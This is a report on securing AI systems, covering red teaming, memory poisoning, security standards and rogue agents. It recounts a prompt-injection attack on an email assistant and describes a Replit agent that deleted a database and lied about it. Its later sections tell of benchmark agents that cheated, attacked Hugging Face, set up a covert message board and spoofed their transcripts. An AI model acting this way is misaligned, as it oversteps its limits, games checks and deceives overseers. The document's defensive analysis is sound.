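Every gate checks for something the development team thought of in advance. Red teamers look for what that team missed and test whether they can get around the threat model's mitigations. If, according to the FoodieAI threat model, a modified ingredient list can't make the chatbot recommend a dangerous product, the red team tries to make it do so. If the attack works, the development team should raise the likelihood score in the threat model and add a test to the pipeline.

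In his January 2026 slides, Sotiropoulos places regular red teaming under detection and tells companies not to assume that assurance is "one and done". He wants it to cover injection, cascading failures, code execution, rogue behaviour and supply-chain tampering. He doesn't say how often to do it, but a new model version or a new tool would be a sensible trigger, because either can invalidate earlier results. Red teaming needn't cost much. Kainos' *Knowing the unknowns* (2025), a write-up of a podcast with Sotiropoulos and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, reports Anderson's suggestion of playing an angry user for a week and seeing what goes wrong.

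The fullest account of the practice is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. It describes each attack by system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact, which is close to a row in a threat model with the attacker added. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The paper recommends starting from the impact and working backwards, because that is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks.

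Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. They cite an earlier analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled an AI phishing detector, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. The robustness gate can miss such attacks, because a model can score well against a computed δ and still fail when someone stretches an image. A team with limited time should add these simple alterations to its pipeline first.

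Red teams can also find weaknesses that appear only when parts are combined. In one Microsoft operation, the testers learned which internal functions a system had, used text from an outside source to make it write a script calling them, then ran the script to extract private data. Separate tests of the model and the surrounding software could have missed this weakness. In another operation, a model that usually refused harmful requests in typed text often complied when the same kind of request was in an image.

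Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark scores a system on harms that are already defined, so it suits an automated gate. Sotiropoulos's reference pipeline includes a benchmark called DecodingTrust, which measures qualities such as toxicity and bias. Red teamers can explore harms that nobody has a test for yet. Automation helps them test more widely, and Microsoft built an open-source tool called PyRIT for that purpose, but it still considers human judgement crucial.

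Their paper describes the experience of a company's own team, and it can't show whether products that went through red teaming had fewer breaches. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, as it is for prompt injection filters.

EchoLeak illustrates this limit. To explain their method, Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine an assistant that summarises emails and a scammer who hides instructions in an email, which could lead to stolen data. Their paper came out in January 2025, the same month Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a very similar flaw in Microsoft's own Copilot. Microsoft's red team clearly understood this kind of attack, but outsiders still found a working example in a shipped product.

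Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had warned a year earlier that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accepted that it can be valuable but found basic disagreement over what the term covers. Governments remain cautious too. In May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes countries published guidance on agents. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarises it as telling companies to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature.

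### Agents that change after release

In January 2026, Sotiropoulos pointed to an industry drive to adapt agents through memory instead of retraining. The agent stores notes from its work and reads them back later, so it can change without a new release, unlike the systems discussed so far. He argues that this moves the risks of fine-tuning out of controlled training pipelines and into live systems.

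Suppose the shopping version of FoodieAI reads a recipe page written by an attacker, stores the note "this household has no allergies", and then puts peanuts in the next basket. The model file hasn't changed, so its hash still matches and nothing has triggered a Jenkins run. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered its long-term memory and influenced its behaviour weeks later.

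The comparison with fine-tuning slightly overstates the danger of memory. A false note usually affects one user, unless agents share a store, whereas a poisoned model affects everyone who uses it. People can also read a note and delete it, but they can't do that with a bad association spread across millions of weights. Memory is worse in that attackers can reach it more easily. They have to get past the data gate to poison a training set, but may need only one conversation or web page to plant a false note.

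In a pipeline-centred method, Jenkins can still test the code that decides what an agent may remember, and run the agent with planted false notes to see how it behaves. But someone has to check the actual notes in the live system. Sotiropoulos recommends isolating memory, encrypting it and validating content before storage. Validation has the same weakness as a prompt injection filter. A rule that text from a stranger can never become a permanent note would be sturdier, but it would also stop the agent from learning about a delivery change from the courier's email.

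Agents also load tools and prompts while running, so an ML SBOM made at release may not describe what the agent uses later. Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests and pinned versions, so that the agent accepts only the exact version the team chose. Each new version then has to pass the pipeline's tests before the agent can use it, and the agent loses some of its ability to pick up new tools by itself.

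In July 2025, the first version of OWASP's guide for people who build agents already recommended sandboxing, audit records and monitoring of agents' behaviour while they run, as well as rigorous checks in CI pipelines and regular red teaming, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, released on 10 November 2026, covers runtime protection, supply-chain security, identity and access controls, and assurance testing for single agents and groups of agents.

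That division of labour is sensible, and it gives Sotiropoulos's orchestrator a narrower role than "single control pane" suggests. A CI pipeline runs when someone submits a change or on a schedule, so it can't stop FoodieAI from paying for the wrong basket mid-conversation. The supermarket would need a separate control between the agent and the checkout, with a spending limit and an allergy check that the agent's memory can't override. Jenkins could test that control before every release.

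## From one project to company security, trustworthy AI and standards

The FoodieAI team could build a spending limit for its shopping agent, but it would need other departments to help run it. Finance would have to set the amount, security operations would have to notice if the agent kept hitting it, and customer service would have to refund unwanted groceries. Sotiropoulos discusses this dependence in the last chapter of his book *Maturing AI Security* (O'Reilly). He considers secure design and MLSecOps essential, but argues that their effectiveness depends on how well they fit the organisation's wider security, goals and compliance duties.

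### AI in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

To make that fit, he uses the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which originally divided a company's security work into five functions: Identify (working out what the company owns and what could go wrong), Protect (putting safeguards in place), Detect (looking for attacks in progress), Respond (handling incidents) and Recover (returning to normal). Sotiropoulos attaches AI work to each of these five. NIST added a sixth function, Govern, in 2024.

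Under Identify, Sotiropoulos wants companies to add AI risks to their existing risk process. He warns that researchers have produced a great many threats that may never occur outside a lab or may not matter to a particular company, so companies need guidelines for deciding which are relevant. A supermarket with such guidelines could avoid spending a month on pixel-level attacks against its dish recogniser. Companies should still revisit the threats they discard, since a lab attack can become practical.

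Under Protect, Sotiropoulos recommends a company-wide policy on acceptable uses of AI, written with people from every department so that it covers all likely uses. He would also make threat models mandatory, because otherwise the FoodieAI team might write a careful one while marketing rents a chatbot that nobody has examined.

Detection changes the most. Sotiropoulos writes that AI "redefines monitoring" because its requests and responses vary. On an ordinary website, an engineer can set an alert for a page that stops returning the expected result. FoodieAI may suggest a different recipe each time it gets the same tomatoes, so the team has to watch for changes in the overall pattern, such as a sudden rise in answers containing links. Sotiropoulos recommends AI-powered anomaly detection, which learns what normal use looks like, and simulated attacks to stress-test the system.

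When attacks are rare, acting on anomaly detection takes a lot of staff time because most alerts are false alarms. Suppose FoodieAI has 50,000 conversations a day, five of them attacks, and the detector catches four but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. Staff would get about 500 false alarms a day along with the four real ones. Actions are easier to monitor than conversations, because an attempt to spend £900 on groceries is unusual whatever the user said beforehand.

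Respond and Recover need new plans too. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), requires companies that run AI systems to create and test plans for both. They should also be able to restore a "known good state". After a ransomware attack, that usually means the last clean backup. But a company might discover a poisoned model months after training it, when every recent backup contains the same poisoned weights. Once the company had identified the dataset responsible, it could use its ML SBOMs to find the affected models, then retrain them or go back to older versions. To help with this, the Code requires developers to document how and where they obtained public training data, and recommends recording the date and time as well. If an agent has a memory, the company would also need to remove any false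 notes from it, because restoring the model leaves them in place.

Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an attack. If FoodieAI recommends a peanut sauce to someone with an allergy, the cause could be a planted instruction, an error in the ingredients database or a model mistake. The supermarket should switch off the feature in all three cases, so its plan needs to name someone who can do that before the cause is known.

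### Security within trustworthy AI

The peanut example is a safety problem even if no attacker was involved. Sotiropoulos argues that AI brings ethics, safety, abuse, misuse and the wider aim of trustworthy AI into company security. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, he goes further and writes that AI security "underpins all aspects of AI Safety". He adds that poor security often causes or worsens problems such as bias, copyright violations and harmful use.

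NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate document from its Cybersecurity Framework, gives security a smaller place. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists security as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relating to all of them.

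Sotiropoulos is right that an attacker who can change a model can undo its other qualities. For example, an attacker could make a fraud detector unfair by poisoning it so that it flags customers from one town. But a detector trained on years of a bank's own biased decisions would be unfair even if it were perfectly secure. Security can protect qualities such as fairness, but developers need other methods to build them into the model. Sotiropoulos gives no figures to support his claim that bias "often" comes from poor security.

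The Guide does contain a good example of a choice that helps both security and explainability. When a company has to explain its fraud decisions, Sotiropoulos recommends a simpler model, such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), over a deep neural network. A customer can then get a clearer reason for a blocked payment. He lists the recommendation among measures against unnecessary complexity, which gives attackers more to exploit.

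Logging creates a conflict between security and privacy. Sotiropoulos advises companies to "log everything with provenance", and the Code requires operators to log users' actions to help investigate incidents. FoodieAI's logs would include questions about diabetes and allergies. UK data protection law limits how much of this data the supermarket can collect and how long it can keep it. Removing the text of the questions would protect users' privacy, but investigators need the exact wording to recognise a prompt injection.

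The Guide recommends recording the privacy risks and their mitigations in a data protection impact assessment. This makes the company confront the conflict, but someone still has to decide what to keep and for how long. The supermarket might keep full conversations for 30 days, restrict who can read them, and then keep only times and tool calls. But in the Gemini attack Sotiropoulos describes, planted text influenced the model weeks later. If an attack is slow enough, the supermarket could delete the evidence before it notices the damage.

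### Rogue agents as insiders

Rogue agents are the last entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos classes them as insider threats, whether they are misaligned or compromised. Security teams normally use that term for employees who misuse their legitimate access. The comparison is useful because the defences don't depend much on the motive. A company can limit an employee's access and split sensitive jobs between two people whether it fears malice or carelessness, and it can do the same with agents. Sotiropoulos also advises monitoring agents for unexpected tool use and new communication partners.

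He illustrates the category with Replit's coding agent, which he says deleted a database while carrying out a maintenance task it had hallucinated. He quotes the accusation that the agent then "hid it and lied about it", and adds that it carried on as if everything were correct.

On the next slide, Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and describes such behaviour as "not a Terminator Movie". He cites an OpenAI paper that, in his summary, found that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. On that view, the Replit agent's false report could be a plausible answer from a model trained to provide one, with no plan to deceive.

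In July 2026, six months after the talk, a much larger incident tested both ideas. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, reconstructs what they did instead.

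Some tasks were accidentally impossible, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents, and one set up a message board by creating directories in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents joined the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

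Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. So they organised projects to fool the scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

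Impossible tasks and the pursuit of a passing score were enough to make these agents misbehave, without an outside attacker tricking them. Sotiropoulos's definition still covers them because it includes misaligned agents, but the causes he lists (repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components) don't fit this case well. A team that built its threat library only from catalogues of attacks could easily miss such cases.

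His Terminator remark is fairly accurate about motive, since the agents were trying to pass a test, but less accurate about deception. The agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale spoofing of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Hallucination is a poor explanation for this, because the agents were falsifying records they expected someone to check.

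The incident also shows some weak points in the insider defences. "Log everything" only helps if the agent can't alter the log, so the company has to record actions from outside the agent's environment. Splitting a job between two agents adds little if they can cooperate. The agents could use the message board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so a review of each agent's privileges might have found nothing wrong. An alert for new communication partners would have been more useful, if someone had thought to monitor the package store.

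Wijk and colleagues' numbers are approximate because they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. A supermarket's shopping agent also has a very different job from agents told to break into software. Still, one of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC warned about agents on 20 August and urged organisations to limit their access, monitor them, and keep the ability to shut them down.

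### From the UK Code to a European standard

Sotiropoulos has had more influence on policy than most authors of security textbooks. The UK Code of Practice, published on 31 January 2025, is voluntary and has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Train staff about AI threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
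| Secure development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
| Secure deployment | Inform and support users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models safely |

The Code builds on the NCSC and CISA guidelines and adds the end-of-life phase. Under one of its rules, which suits prompt injection well, developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the company operating the system, and that company must tell its users.

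During the consultation, organisations asked for more help putting the Code into practice. DSIT commissioned Sotiropoulos to write the Implementation Guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. For each provision, he sets out the threats and gives example measures for four scenarios: a chatbot built on someone else's language model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation developing an open-access model.

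The scenarios let him adjust the work to the company. For example, all staff have to keep up with new AI threats. In the chatbot scenario, a large organisation reviews its training material at least once a year, while a small one can keep a log of major developments and discuss them at knowledge-sharing sessions. These instructions are much closer to a working procedure than the Code, which covers the same duty in two sentences.

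In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government planned to submit the Code as the basis for a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard, TS 104 223, and Sotiropoulos's Guide as the basis for an accompanying document, TR 104 128. ETSI published TR 104 128 in May 2025 as its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Biographies of Sotiropoulos blur the difference between the standard and the accompanying document. The one in SC World's *Agentic Security Risks* describes his Guide as "now adopted as a global ETSI standard", and his January 2026 slides call it part of the standard.

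ETSI then adopted the standard as a European one, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). Its text, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), keeps the Code's 13 principles and five phases. It lists Sotiropoulos's companion Guide, TR 104 128, among references that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". A company can therefore meet the standard without following his examples, although many will probably need something like them to work out what its short provisions mean in practice.

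Sotiropoulos's slides also describe an "Agentic Addendum" as in progress, but it does not seem to have appeared. DSIT's page for the Code showed no updates in May 2026, although techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) had reported in January that the government would soon align the Code with the new standard. In July, the responsible committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, featured several newer documents but no addendum on agents. The programme for ETSI's October security conference listed *EN 304 223* (2026), a talk by the committee's chair, Cadzow, on the existing standard as a baseline for agentic AI. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) already published such an addendum to its own AI security guidelines, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), in June.

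### Why companies fall behind

Sotiropoulos says that some companies don't apply security standards because business pressure drives AI adoption faster than security can mature. On his slides, 70% of senior executives said that innovation takes precedence over security, although 84% called security important. Only 24% of generative AI projects are being secured. Employees add to the problem through "shadow AI", meaning tools they use without approval. He puts unapproved use at 55% and uploading of sensitive data at 48%. He also reports that 98% of security leaders, who are supposed to fix these problems, work beyond their contracted hours and that about a quarter are considering leaving.

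The slides don't cite the surveys behind these numbers, so a reader can't check who took part or what counted as a "secured" project. It is also unclear whether the 55% refers to all employees or only to those who use AI. His explanation is plausible, but without sources the percentages add little support.

In June 2026, OWASP responded with a maturity framework for companies that use agents. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the framework compares what a company has deployed with how well it governs it. The six levels of adoption run from shadow AI through vendors' assistants and staff-built agents to custom agents developed in-house. The four levels of governance run from no formal recognition of agents' risks to continuous oversight, with live monitoring and kill switches. A coloured grid shows which levels of adoption and governance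 match. If governance is too weak for an agent, the company can improve its controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy.

Reducing autonomy is a valuable option because an overstretched team can do it quickly. If the supermarket can't yet monitor its shopping agent continuously, it could let the agent fill a basket but have the customer pay. The grid is less helpful with shadow AI, because a company can't compare an agent with its controls until it knows the agent exists. It has to look for unapproved tools first.

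Sotiropoulos said the framework was also meant to reduce the burden on its readers. "There is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again," he told the audience. OWASP is partly responsible for that burden. Sotiropoulos's own exposure spectrum from January sorts agents into eight levels, and a team that had learned to use it now has another scale with six.

OWASP also launched an Agentic Research Council that month to bring together researchers, companies and governments. According to Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, the council will keep a public list of research topics, sponsor PhD work and turn findings into guidance and tools. Sotiropoulos argued that agents acting at machine speed shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, so defenders need to shift their attention from development to monitoring and controlling agents as they run.

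The council's first topic is multi-agent security. Sotiropoulos co-wrote the paper *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which argues that studying agents one at a time is no longer enough, because together they can find new tools and create attack routes that nobody could see when the system was designed. The council formally launched on 4 June. Less than five weeks later, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in the package store.
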